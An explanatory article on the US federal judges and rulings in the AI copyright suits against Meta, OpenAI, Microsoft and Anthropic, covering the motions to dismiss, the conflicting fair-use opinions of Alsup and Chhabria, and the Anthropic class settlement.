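# The federal judges in the major AI copyright cases and Musk v. OpenAI, and what they ruled

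## The judges, the courts and the first rulings on which claims could proceed

Since 2023, authors, newspapers and one of OpenAI's founders have filed US federal lawsuits against companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most are copyright suits over whether a company may copy books and news articles to train a model, and who is liable when the model's output resembles them. Elon Musk's suit is about whether OpenAI could move away from its original nonprofit form. Five district judges and one magistrate judge have issued many of the most important rulings so far.

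Four of the judges are from the Northern District of California. Vince Chhabria, whom President Obama nominated in 2013, presides over *Kadrey v. Meta*. William Alsup, whom President Clinton nominated in 1999 according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Alsup, William Haskell*, presided over *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He took inactive status late in 2025, according to Eslinger's *'Best Judicial System In The World'* (2026), and no longer hears cases. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a Biden appointee, presided over *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and later approved the settlement in *Bartz*. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, an Obama appointee who joined the court in 2011, presided over Musk's trial against OpenAI. She became chief judge of the district on 1 July 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Gonzalez Rogers is named chief judge of Northern District* (2026). In the Southern District of New York, Sidney Stein, a Clinton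 appointee, oversees the combined copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles its disputes over evidence. The district's judges, not a president, appointed Wang, and Stein can review her orders.

A civil case opens with a complaint. The defendant may respond with a motion to dismiss, a request to end a claim early because the complaint, even if true, does not state a valid legal claim. A judge can dismiss a claim with leave to amend, which lets the plaintiff try again, or with prejudice, which ends the claim. Surviving claims go to discovery, where each side must hand over evidence. Often the next step is summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the evidence leaves no genuine factual dispute that matters. Many of the authors' suits are proposed class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs represent many people with the same claim once a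 judge certifies the class.

The companies' main defence is fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. On the first factor, it helps the defendant if the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character.

A district judge's rulings bind the parties to the case but not other judges. District judges must follow precedent only from the Supreme Court and their regional appeals court, which is the Ninth Circuit for California and the Second Circuit for New York. When similar cases are filed in several districts, a panel of judges can send them all to one judge for pretrial proceedings, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation, or MDL.

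### California: what a complaint about a language model has to allege

Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta over its LLaMA language models. Meta asked Chhabria to dismiss everything except the claim that copying the books for training was itself infringement. He granted the request on 20 November 2023 in a four-page ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2023). One of the dismissed theories was that the models were themselves infringing "derivative works", because they could not function without the expressive information extracted from the books. Chhabria called this "nonsensical". The Copyright Act defines a derivative work as one that recasts, transforms or adapts an earlier work, and he saw no way to understand LLaMA as an adaptation of any book. He ruled only on the theory as the plaintiffs had pleaded it, and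 did not decide whether a model that can recite a passage word for word contains a copy of that passage.

The authors also argued that every output of LLaMA was an infringing derivative work, but they did not describe any. They said they did not need to show that any output resembled their books because Meta had copied the books whole during training, and they cited *Range Road Music*, a Ninth Circuit case about songs performed in a bar. Chhabria thought that case was irrelevant because its plaintiffs had unrebutted evidence that the songs performed were the protected songs, so similarity was not in question. Authors who do not contend that a model produces actual copies have to allege, and eventually prove, that its outputs are similar enough to infringe.

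Most of the state-law claims failed because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state claims protecting the same rights. Chhabria allowed the plaintiffs to amend every claim except negligence. According to NYU's *Court Dismisses Most Claims in Authors’ Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, they then pursued only direct infringement. Chhabria ruled on fair use for that claim in June 2025.

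Martínez-Olguín heard a nearly identical complaint against OpenAI. Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman, Christopher Golden and Kadrey alleged that OpenAI had copied their books into its training data, and they attached ChatGPT's accurate summaries of the books. OpenAI moved to dismiss five of their six claims, all but direct infringement. A court deciding a motion to dismiss takes the complaint's facts as true, and this complaint alleged the copying of registered books, so OpenAI had little basis for seeking dismissal of that claim. Its main defense was fair use, which usually requires evidence. The Fashion Law's *OpenAI Nabs Partial Win in Latest Round of Authors’ Copyright Lawsuit* similarly suggested that the company probably wanted to win on fair use and get ahead of later suits.

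Her reasons are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the Motions to Dismiss* (12 February 2024). A defendant is vicariously liable if someone else infringed directly and the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the conduct and a direct financial interest in it. The plaintiffs relied on *Range Road* again, and she rejected the argument for much the same reason as Chhabria. They had attached the summaries but did not allege that any particular output was substantially similar to a book. She dismissed the claim without considering supervision or financial interest.

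The claim about copyright information rested on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing details such as title, author and owner, or distributing copies knowing that these details have been removed. In either case the defendant must know, or have reason to know, that this will enable or conceal infringement. The authors said that OpenAI's training process removed the information "by design", but they gave no facts to support this, and their own exhibits undercut it because the ChatGPT summaries still named Tremblay and Silverman. Martínez-Olguín contrasted a suit against GitHub, in which programmers had alleged that the defendants knew where such notices usually appeared and trained their programs to drop them. She added that even if OpenAI had deleted names from an internal dataset, the authors had not shown why it should have known that ChatGPT's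 output would then help anyone infringe. The distribution claim failed because the statute covers works and copies of works, and the authors had alleged only "derivative" outputs.

The negligence claim failed because the authors could not identify a duty, since merely possessing someone's book does not create a special relationship with its author. The unjust enrichment claim failed because a plaintiff ordinarily has to show that the defendant obtained the benefit by mistake, fraud, coercion or request, and the authors had alleged none of these.

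The remaining claim was under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that are unlawful, fraudulent or unfair. Martínez-Olguín dismissed the "unlawful" and "fraudulent" versions because they depended on the DMCA claim, which had failed. She let the "unfair" version proceed. Under one California test, a practice is unfair if the harm to the victim outweighs the usefulness of the conduct, and she thought that training on copyrighted books for commercial profit might meet that test. She noted in a footnote that OpenAI had not argued preemption against this claim and that the Copyright Act might well displace it. Chhabria had already dismissed a similar claim as preempted, so the different result in February had more to do with OpenAI's arguments than with any disagreement between the two judges.

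OpenAI moved again to dismiss the unfair competition claim. On 30 July 2024 Martínez-Olguín held that the claim was preempted because it was "qualitatively the same as the direct copyright infringement claim", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dodges Unfair Competition Claim in Sarah Silverman Case* (2024). She dismissed it without leave to amend, according to Akin Gump's *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case* (2024). The only claim left in *Tremblay* was direct copyright infringement, which OpenAI had never asked her to dismiss.

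### The move to New York and Stein's ruling in the newspaper cases

By then OpenAI and Microsoft were also defending suits in New York. The New York Times had sued in December 2023, eight regional papers led by the New York Daily News in April 2024, and the Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit that publishes *Mother Jones*, in June 2024. Authors had sued there too. In April 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent the California cases against OpenAI, including *Tremblay*, to Stein. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) put the total at roughly a dozen cases. Each transferred suit remains a separate case and should return to its original court if it needs a trial. Until then Stein decides every important motion, including the fair-use motions now pending.

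He published his first long opinion at almost the same time. He had announced the results on 26 March, and he gave his reasons on 4 April in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York.

Stein first considered whether the newspapers had sued too late. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and OpenAI argued that the Times and the regional papers had missed that deadline for claims over training datasets from 2019 and 2020. In the Second Circuit, the three years start when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it with due diligence. OpenAI pointed to a November 2020 Times article, which reported that the company had trained GPT-3 on nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet. Stein rejected the argument because the article did not show that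 OpenAI had copied the Times's own journalism, and because the Second Circuit refuses to hold sophisticated publishers to a stricter standard. He allowed OpenAI to raise the defense again if discovery showed that the papers had known about the infringement earlier.

The publishers claimed contributory infringement as a fallback. If a court decided that the user who types a prompt makes the infringing copy, they wanted the companies held liable for helping. The two sides disagreed about how much the companies had to know. In the Second Circuit, it is enough that a defendant knew or had reason to know of the infringement, while the Ninth Circuit requires actual knowledge of specific infringing acts or wilful blindness to them. Stein applied the Second Circuit's rule and found that the complaints alleged enough to meet it. He cited more than 100 pages of sample outputs in one exhibit to the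 Times complaint, public reports of users drawing out copyrighted text, and the Times's own warning to the companies.

The companies also invoked *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable for what its buyers taped, because the machine had substantial lawful uses. Stein distinguished the case because Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale, while OpenAI's models respond to every prompt, and because Sony had not built the recorder out of the works that people later copied with it. In a reading that became very important a year later, he also found that *Sony* left room for liability based on "material contribution", which means helping an infringement while knowing or having reason to know of it.

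Stein dismissed some of the publishers' claims over the removal of copyright information and let others proceed. The Times argued that because ChatGPT's outputs lacked bylines and notices, OpenAI must have removed them in training, and it used the phrase that had failed in *Tremblay*, "by design". Stein dismissed this claim because the outputs were excerpts, and the notices could easily have stayed in the training data without appearing in them. The Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting named two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, which they said OpenAI had used to extract article text from web pages, and explained how these programs leave out copyright notices. Stein let their removal claims against OpenAI proceed. He dismissed all the removal claims against Microsoft because no publisher had alleged anything comparable about it.

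The claims about distributing stripped copies failed in all three suits. The Times and the Daily News group had shown only partial articles, often breaking off mid-sentence, and Stein held that the statute requires something close to a complete copy. He feared that a looser rule would expose anyone who posts a block quotation without its byline to liability. In December 2025 he allowed the same kind of claim by the digital publisher Ziff Davis to proceed. He relied partly on an allegation that a sample of training data OpenAI had posted online contained hundreds of full copies of Ziff Davis articles (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein, 2025). Across *Tremblay*, the Times case and Ziff Davis, these claims have fairly consistently survived when the plaintiff could say which program removed the information or point to a whole copy without it.

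The publishers' misappropriation claim fared worst, and Stein dismissed it with prejudice. New York recognises a narrow tort of taking "hot news", which escapes preemption by federal copyright law only if the defendant free-rides on time-sensitive reporting and passes it off as its own. The prompts in the complaints either named the article or quoted it, and most of the answers to prompts that gave a title repeated that title, so nobody in those exchanges could have mistaken the Times's reporting for OpenAI's. Product recommendations from Wirecutter, the Times's review site, were not time-sensitive news. Stein allowed that the companies might well be profiting from work they had not paid for, but held that this grievance belongs to copyright law.

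### Summaries of news and summaries of novels

The same opinion contains a ruling on summaries that seems inconsistent with what Stein decided six months later. The Center for Investigative Reporting had claimed that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot infringed its articles by "abridging" them, usually into bullet points. To infringe, a text must be substantially similar to what copyright protects in the original. Copyright protects a news story's wording and arrangement, but anyone may use its facts. Stein compared the summaries with the articles and found that they shared facts but differed in style, tone, length and sentence structure. He dismissed this part of the claim with prejudice, without waiting for evidence.

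On 27 October 2025, however, he ruled for the authors, denying OpenAI's request to dismiss their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe. He based the decision on two outputs about George R. R. Martin's novels, a summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for a sequel. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, a post on a blog that follows these suits, quotes him as having "no doubt" that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel, because it took over Martin's "setting, plot, and characters". The Law Reporters' *NY Judge Rejects OpenAI Bid* quotes a passage saying that the summary also conveyed "the overall tone and feel of the original work".

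Both rulings apply the principle that a court sets aside whatever copyright does not protect and compares the rest. Once the facts are removed from a bulleted summary of an investigation, hardly any of the reporter's own expression is left. But a novelist invents the events, people and places, so a detailed summary of a novel reproduces much of that invention even if it copies no sentences. The same is true of a sequel outline that takes Martin's characters in a new direction.

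In the October ruling, Stein decided only that a jury could find similarity, not that the outputs infringe. OpenAI can still argue fair use. That defense probably has to remain available, because encyclopedias and study guides also contain detailed plot summaries, and a rule that considered only substantial similarity would threaten them too. Still, the ruling preserved an issue that was missing from the Anthropic and Meta cases, where the authors alleged no infringing outputs. It also shows how much the *Tremblay* authors' pleading hurt their case in 2024. They had summaries of their books but never argued that the summaries themselves were too similar to the originals.

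A day later, Stein refused OpenAI's request to strike the authors' claims about the company's downloading of books from pirate libraries. OpenAI had argued that an order from May barred new claims. Stein held that the authors' theory had changed but that the underlying claims and facts were already in the earlier pleadings, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025).

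### The Supreme Court and the end of the contributory claims

Stein let Ziff Davis's contributory claim proceed in December 2025, again reasoning that having reason to know of users' infringement is enough. The Supreme Court was then considering *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, a dispute over an internet provider's liability for its subscribers' piracy. *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) warned that the outcome might make his standard legally wrong.

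In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that contributory infringement requires proof that the service provider acted intentionally, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times’ contributory infringement claims fails under Supreme Court’s standard* (2026). Knowing, or having reason to know, that some customers infringe is no longer enough. The publishers had based their claim on material contribution and knowledge, so the ruling removed its legal basis. In June OpenAI asked Stein for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based only on the parties' filed papers. The Times then dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), and Ziff Davis dropped its own.

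The Times and the Daily News group tried to salvage part of their case against Microsoft by amending their complaints to allege that it had been more deeply involved in training OpenAI's models. In early August, Stein refused to allow the amendments because the newspapers had not shown good cause for adding new theories so late in the litigation, Whitford reported in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (2026).

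The loss matters most if a court eventually decides that users, rather than OpenAI, make the copies that appear in ChatGPT's answers. The publishers had pleaded contributory infringement to cover that possibility. The Times and the Daily News group had also pleaded vicarious infringement, which the companies did not move to dismiss, but that claim requires them to prove control and a direct financial interest. The publishers' simplest way to establish liability for outputs is now to prove that OpenAI itself does the copying.

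## Two rulings on fair use in June 2025: Alsup and Chhabria

In June 2025, Alsup and Chhabria ruled two days apart on whether fair use excuses copying books to train language models. Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit against the maker of the Claude chatbot, and Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both companies had downloaded books from shadow libraries, which are online collections of pirated books. Both judges thought training a language model was a highly transformative use, but they disagreed about the harm to authors and about the piracy.

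### Alsup on training, scanning and the pirated library

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025, before deciding whether to certify a class. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* called the ruling the first substantive decision on fair use and generative AI.

*Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how Anthropic got its books. In early 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, for a total of more than seven million pirated copies. In 2024 the company began buying print books instead,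 often second-hand, and spent many millions of dollars on them. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put the pirated and scanned files into a central library that it planned to keep forever, and its engineers chose books from the library to train its models.

Alsup found that this copying served three separate uses, rejecting Anthropic's argument that it all served one, training. He relied on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court told judges to evaluate each use of a work separately.

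Alsup ruled that training the models was fair use. He considered it "spectacularly" transformative because the models had learned statistical relationships between fragments of text to write new text. He assumed in the authors' favor that the models had memorized the books almost word for word. This did not change the result because Anthropic had placed filtering software between the models and the public, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing passage. If it had, he wrote, they "would have a different case". The books' creative character weighed against Anthropic, but Alsup found it reasonable to copy them whole because training requires an enormous amount of text and none of the copied text reached the public.

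Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for a narrower reason that did not depend on training. Anthropic owned the print copies and could keep them as long as it liked. Each scan replaced a paper copy that the company had destroyed, so the number of copies did not grow. There was also no evidence that anyone outside the company had received a scan. Alsup compared this to putting purchased journals on microfilm to save space. A company that kept the paper books or shared the scans would have a harder time relying on this part of the ruling.

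Alsup ruled that keeping the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them, and Alsup treated building a permanent, general-purpose library as a separate use that was not transformative. All four fair use factors weighed against the company. It could have bought these books, so each pirated copy displaced demand for a legitimate one. Anthropic's own lawyer had said at the hearing that a researcher cannot simply take any textbook, because that would destroy academic publishing. Buying a copy later would not cancel the liability, though it might affect the damages. Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, but the parties settled first.

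Alsup also doubted that any company could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it, even if the company trained on the copy immediately and then deleted it. He did not need to settle that question, and left it undecided, because Anthropic had deleted nothing.

### Chhabria's four factors

The thirteen plaintiffs in *Kadrey* are mostly well-known novelists. Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of their books to train its Llama models. The company first tried to buy licenses, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, but publishers generally did not hold the rights to license books for AI training. Meta downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to test whether the books in it were useful, and decided to train on them in spring 2023, after the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg. It added Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries,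 in early 2024.

Chhabria, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (788 F. Supp. 3d 1026) on 25 June 2025. He found that the first factor, the purpose of the use, favored Meta, because people read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education but use Meta's Llama to edit emails, translate or write code. Meta expected its generative AI to earn between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. This commercial motive counted against Meta, but not enough to change the result.

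The second factor, the nature of the work, favored the authors. Meta said it had extracted only statistics about language. Chhabria replied that those statistics describe word order, word choice and syntax, which are how a writer expresses an idea. He said a model needs good prose to learn to write well, whereas the Google Books search database would work equally well if the books were gibberish. But this factor rarely decides a case. The third factor, the amount taken, favored Meta even though it had copied whole books, because a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one.

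That left the effect on the market, which Chhabria considered the most important factor. The authors first argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books. Neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract training text. The Second Circuit had allowed Google Books to show scattered snippets amounting to as much as 16% of a book, and Chhabria saw no threat to sales from Llama's much shorter fragments.

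The authors argued mainly that Meta had deprived them of license fees for AI training. Chhabria thought this argument was circular. Anyone who sues over unlicensed copying can say that the defendant should have paid for a license, so if that loss counted, the copyright owner would win the fourth factor every time. Alsup had also rejected the argument, although he assumed that a market for training licenses could develop.

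Chhabria thought the authors should have argued market dilution, the theory that AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of those works copies theirs. He expected the harm to vary by author and type of work. AI-generated books probably would not hurt sales of Agatha Christie, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He thought news articles and gardening guides were more vulnerable than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. He predicted that authors would often win cases like this one by arguing dilution.

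But these authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. When Meta pointed out that they had no evidence of lost sales, they briefly cited an expert report that discussed AI-generated books "flooding Amazon". Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria noted that the authors had not shown that Llama, rather than some other model, could write such books, or that the books competed with theirs. They also had no estimate of the sales they had lost or would lose, and had not compared their position with what it would be if developers could not train on copyrighted books. That comparison may be the hardest to make, because a model trained only on older or licensed books could also produce large numbers of novels, and the authors would have to show how much books like theirs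 had added to the model's ability to write them.

Fair use is a defense, so Meta had the burden of proof. But once Meta had offered evidence of no harm, the plaintiffs needed some evidence of harm to take the case to a jury. They asked Chhabria to infer the harm, as the Second Circuit had done in the case against the Internet Archive, which let people download complete copies of books for free. Those copies were an obvious substitute for buying the books. To infer harm from Llama, Chhabria would have had to assume that people could and would use it to write books, that readers would buy those books instead of the plaintiffs', and that training on copyrighted material had made Llama meaningfully better at writing them.

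This is why Meta won even though Chhabria thought that such training would be illegal "in many circumstances". He wrote that the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and that his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. The ruling bound only the thirteen authors because he had not certified a class. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an entry in the U.S. Copyright Office's index of fair-use cases, lists the outcome as "Fair use found", which is accurate but easy to misread. Chhabria also dismissed Meta's warning that an adverse ruling would stop the development of language models. He reasoned that developers will pay for books if they are as valuable for training as Meta said.

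### Schoolchildren, competition and piracy

In *Bartz*, the authors were the first to compare the model to a human student. They said that training Claude was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup used the comparison against them, reasoning that readers don't pay an author each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. He said that the authors' complaint about an explosion of competing works was no different from objecting to "training schoolchildren to write well", which would also produce competitors.

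The most serious criticism of Alsup's ruling is Chhabria's response to this passage. He called the analogy "inapt" and accused Alsup of "blowing off the most important factor" in the analysis. A schoolteacher produces a few writers, each of whom needs months or years to finish a book, but one person with a language model can produce countless books with very little time or creativity. Chhabria also counted this difference in scale in Meta's favor on the first factor, saying that a tool available to everyone could multiply creative expression far more than teaching individual people could.

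Alsup did address this objection in his opinion. He assumed that the explosion of competing works would happen but held that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. He cited *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a game company to copy Sega's code so that it could make its own compatible games. If he is right, the number of new books does not matter as long as none of them copies protected expression, and an author could not defeat fair use even by proving that those books reduced sales.

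Meta and a group of law professors supporting it made a similar objection to dilution, arguing that a model's outputs should count as market harm only if the outputs themselves infringe. The objection is strong because copyright leaves everyone free to use a style, subject or genre, so a novelist who loses readers to a rival in the same genre ordinarily has no claim.

Chhabria answered that the Supreme Court has described the relevant harm as market substitution, and that a reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has substituted one for the other. Earlier courts could ignore this effect because they usually compared one book with another. He distinguished *Sega* because the game company had copied the code to reach its functional parts, whereas a language model competes better because it has learned from the authors' expression. He could have added that his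 theory applies only to a company that has already copied the books and needs a legal defense for doing so, so it does not stop anyone from writing in a genre. His reasoning on this point seems stronger than Alsup's, though his remarks on dilution were arguably unnecessary to the ruling, which Meta won.

The judges also disagreed about downloading. Alsup considered how Anthropic had used each copy and judged the pirated library separately from the training. Chhabria accepted that downloading and training are different uses, but he judged the download by its ultimate purpose and cited Alsup's order as holding the opposite. He thought calling the download piracy assumed the answer, because a fair-use analysis is meant to decide whether the copying was unlawful. His example was a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries.

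This difference comes partly from the facts. Anthropic kept books that it had decided not to train on, while the *Kadrey* plaintiffs could not identify any download that Meta had made for another purpose. But Alsup's doubts about copies that a company uses once and deletes suggest he would have been less forgiving of Meta than Chhabria was. The judges also disagreed about lost sales. Chhabria thought a few missed sales to AI developers could not outweigh such a transformative use, while Alsup asked what would happen if everyone took books this way and concluded that it would destroy the market.

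### A model trained on pirated romance novels

Suppose a company downloads 10,000 romance novels from a shadow library and trains a general-purpose model on them. Its users then publish thousands of new romances that copy no passage, plot or character from the originals.

Under Alsup's reasoning, the training is fair use and the new romances are lawful competition. The novelists can still win a claim over the downloads. If the company kept the files in a permanent library, it infringed, and the novelists do not need sales figures to prove it. If it trained on the files and deleted them straight away, Alsup would probably rule against it, but he did not decide that question. If the company had instead bought 10,000 used paperbacks, scanned them and destroyed the paper, the novelists would have no claim.

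Chhabria would consider the downloading and training together. He would call the use transformative, though perhaps less so if the company had designed the model to write competing romances. The result would then depend on the evidence about sales, and he gives the typical romance novel as an example of a work at risk. If a little-known novelist showed that the model's books were taking her readers, and that training on copyrighted novels had made it better at this, she would have a good chance of defeating the fair-use defense for both the downloads and the training. A famous novelist might lose, because her readers want books by her in particular. If none of the novelists brought evidence about sales, the company would win on both, as Meta did.

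Under Alsup's approach, a company can therefore avoid most of the risk by buying one copy of each book. That helps much less under Chhabria's approach, because the harm comes from what the model produces, and a company whose model competes with the books will generally need a license.

### The torrenting claims and the case since 2025

The 2025 ruling covered Meta's copying of the books but left open whether the company had distributed them. Meta downloaded the shadow libraries with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which each user downloads pieces of a file from many others and, by default, uploads pieces to other users during and after the download. A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent uploading after a download had finished, but apparently not while it was in progress. The authors say that Meta must therefore have distributed some of what it downloaded. Meta answers that this does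 not prove it uploaded any of their books, and it also claims fair use.

On 25 March 2026, Chhabria allowed the authors to add a claim of contributory infringement (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*). They allege that by uploading the books, Meta helped other BitTorrent users copy them. Their lawyers could have included this claim in November 2024, when they added the distribution claim based on the same facts. They apparently thought of it only after seeing a separate suit against Meta by the publisher Entrepreneur Media. The lawyers blamed the delay on Meta producing evidence late, which Chhabria called "doubletalk".

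He "reluctantly" granted the request anyway, mainly to protect authors who are not yet part of the case. If he refused and a certified class later lost a trial on distribution, those authors might never be able to bring the contributory claim. Meta also had to defend against the same claim by Entrepreneur Media on the same schedule, so adding it here would cause little extra trouble. He refused to allow discovery about the class until the named authors get past summary judgment on both torrenting claims.

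Since the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision that month, the authors have to show that Meta acted intentionally. They allege that Meta left uploading on during downloads to keep them fast. That might help their case, but Meta could have wanted faster downloads without wanting other people to infringe. On 19 October 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to identify everyone who decided to download or torrent LibGen and Anna's Archive, and to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it later deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Meta's answers could help show intent.

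The next major date is 25 February 2027, when Chhabria will hear motions that could end claims before trial. He kept that date in an October order covering *Kadrey* and the related suits, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). The first trial, on 3 May, is Entrepreneur Media's, and if it settles, the next individual suit will take its place. On 28 October Chhabria took over three more suits by authors against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). The thirteen *Kadrey* authors have asked him to let them appeal his fair-use ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

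### Later courts

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit rejected a fair-use defense by Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' Westlaw summaries of court opinions to build a competing legal search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The decision is hard to count as support for either Alsup or Chhabria, because Ross's tool found existing opinions and wrote nothing new. Alsup had declined to follow the trial court's ruling in the same case for that reason.

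Judge Eumi Lee of the Northern District of California is considering the fair use question in music publishers' suit over Anthropic's use of song lyrics. At a hearing on 21 October, she appeared open to the company's defense, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which outputs were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

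## The Anthropic settlement, the ChatGPT logs and the pending OpenAI decision

After Alsup's fair-use ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over its pirated library, but only against three writers and their companies, with six books at issue. Copyright owners who register in time can claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work without proving lost sales, so Anthropic would have owed them at most about $900,000. Three weeks after the fair-use ruling, Alsup let the writers sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

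### The class and the size of the risk

Alsup certified the class on 17 July 2025 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Class Certification*, 2025). It covered everyone, including publishers, who owned the right to copy a book that Anthropic had downloaded from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror. It also covered authors who had signed that right over to a publisher in return for royalties. The book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. These registration deadlines meant that every member could claim statutory damages. Alsup wrote the definition himself after the parties had filed their briefs, so neither side had a proper chance to argue about its consequences, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz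 v. Anthropic* (2025).

Anthropic objected that it would be a nightmare to work out which books it had taken and who owned them. But co-founder Ben Mann had also downloaded LibGen's catalog, which listed each book's title, author, ISBN and hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone can identify a book in Anthropic's copy by recomputing its hash and finding the match in the catalog. The Pirate Library Mirror had a similar catalog. Books3 had only file names, some as vague as "math", and Alsup left it out of the class. He also left out the books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, because he had already ruled the scanning fair use. He expected few disputes over ownership, since authors and publishers do business together and would usually agree on how to divide the money.

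The company also warned of "ruinous" damages of $150,000 for each of five million books, or $750 billion in total. Alsup answered that Ninth Circuit precedent does not let a judge refuse to certify a class because the potential damages are enormous. Otherwise, he reasoned, copying more works would make a company safer from a class action.

The final list was much shorter than five million because many files were duplicates or did not meet the requirements for the class. It had 482,460 works, which gives these totals:

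| Damages per work | Total |
|---|---|
| $200, the minimum if the infringer reasonably believed the use was fair | $96.5 million |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement before costs | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about four times the ordinary minimum and 2% of the maximum. A jury was unlikely to award the maximum for every book, but an average of $10,000 per book would have cost Anthropic $4.8 billion. Anthropic also faced evidence of wilfulness. When the Pirate Library Mirror became available, Mann messaged colleagues "[J]ust in time!", and one replied "zlibrary my beloved", referring to the pirate site that the mirror copied.

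Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification, but the parties agreed on settlement terms in August 2025, before the court acted. The Ninth Circuit therefore never considered the certification or Alsup's ruling on the pirated library.

### Approving the settlement

A judge has to approve a class settlement because it binds people who never hired the lawyers. Alsup declined to approve the first version on 8 September 2025 because the parties had not finished the list of works or decided how owners would claim their money. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September and published his reasons in October. He added a sentence to the class definition limiting it to works on the list. The class's lawyers had promised him they would collect their fees as authors were paid, not as Anthropic paid into the fund.

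Martínez-Olguín took over after Alsup stopped hearing cases. She held a hearing in May 2026 and gave the settlement final approval on 20 July (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%. Only 350 people or companies had validly opted out on time, covering 1,802 works. The court received 54 objections and comments.

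Many objectors thought $3,000 a book was too little when the law allows up to $150,000. Martínez-Olguín replied that they had not accounted for the risk that the class would lose at trial and receive nothing. Even a multibillion-dollar verdict might not have survived, because courts have questioned whether such large awards violate due process. Other objectors wanted more books on the list, but she pointed out that owners of the omitted books keep all their claims. She also rejected requests to make Anthropic delete its models, credit its sources or set up a licensing scheme, because they went beyond what this settlement could provide.

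Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It can keep its models. The company said it had not trained any commercially released model on its LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror datasets.

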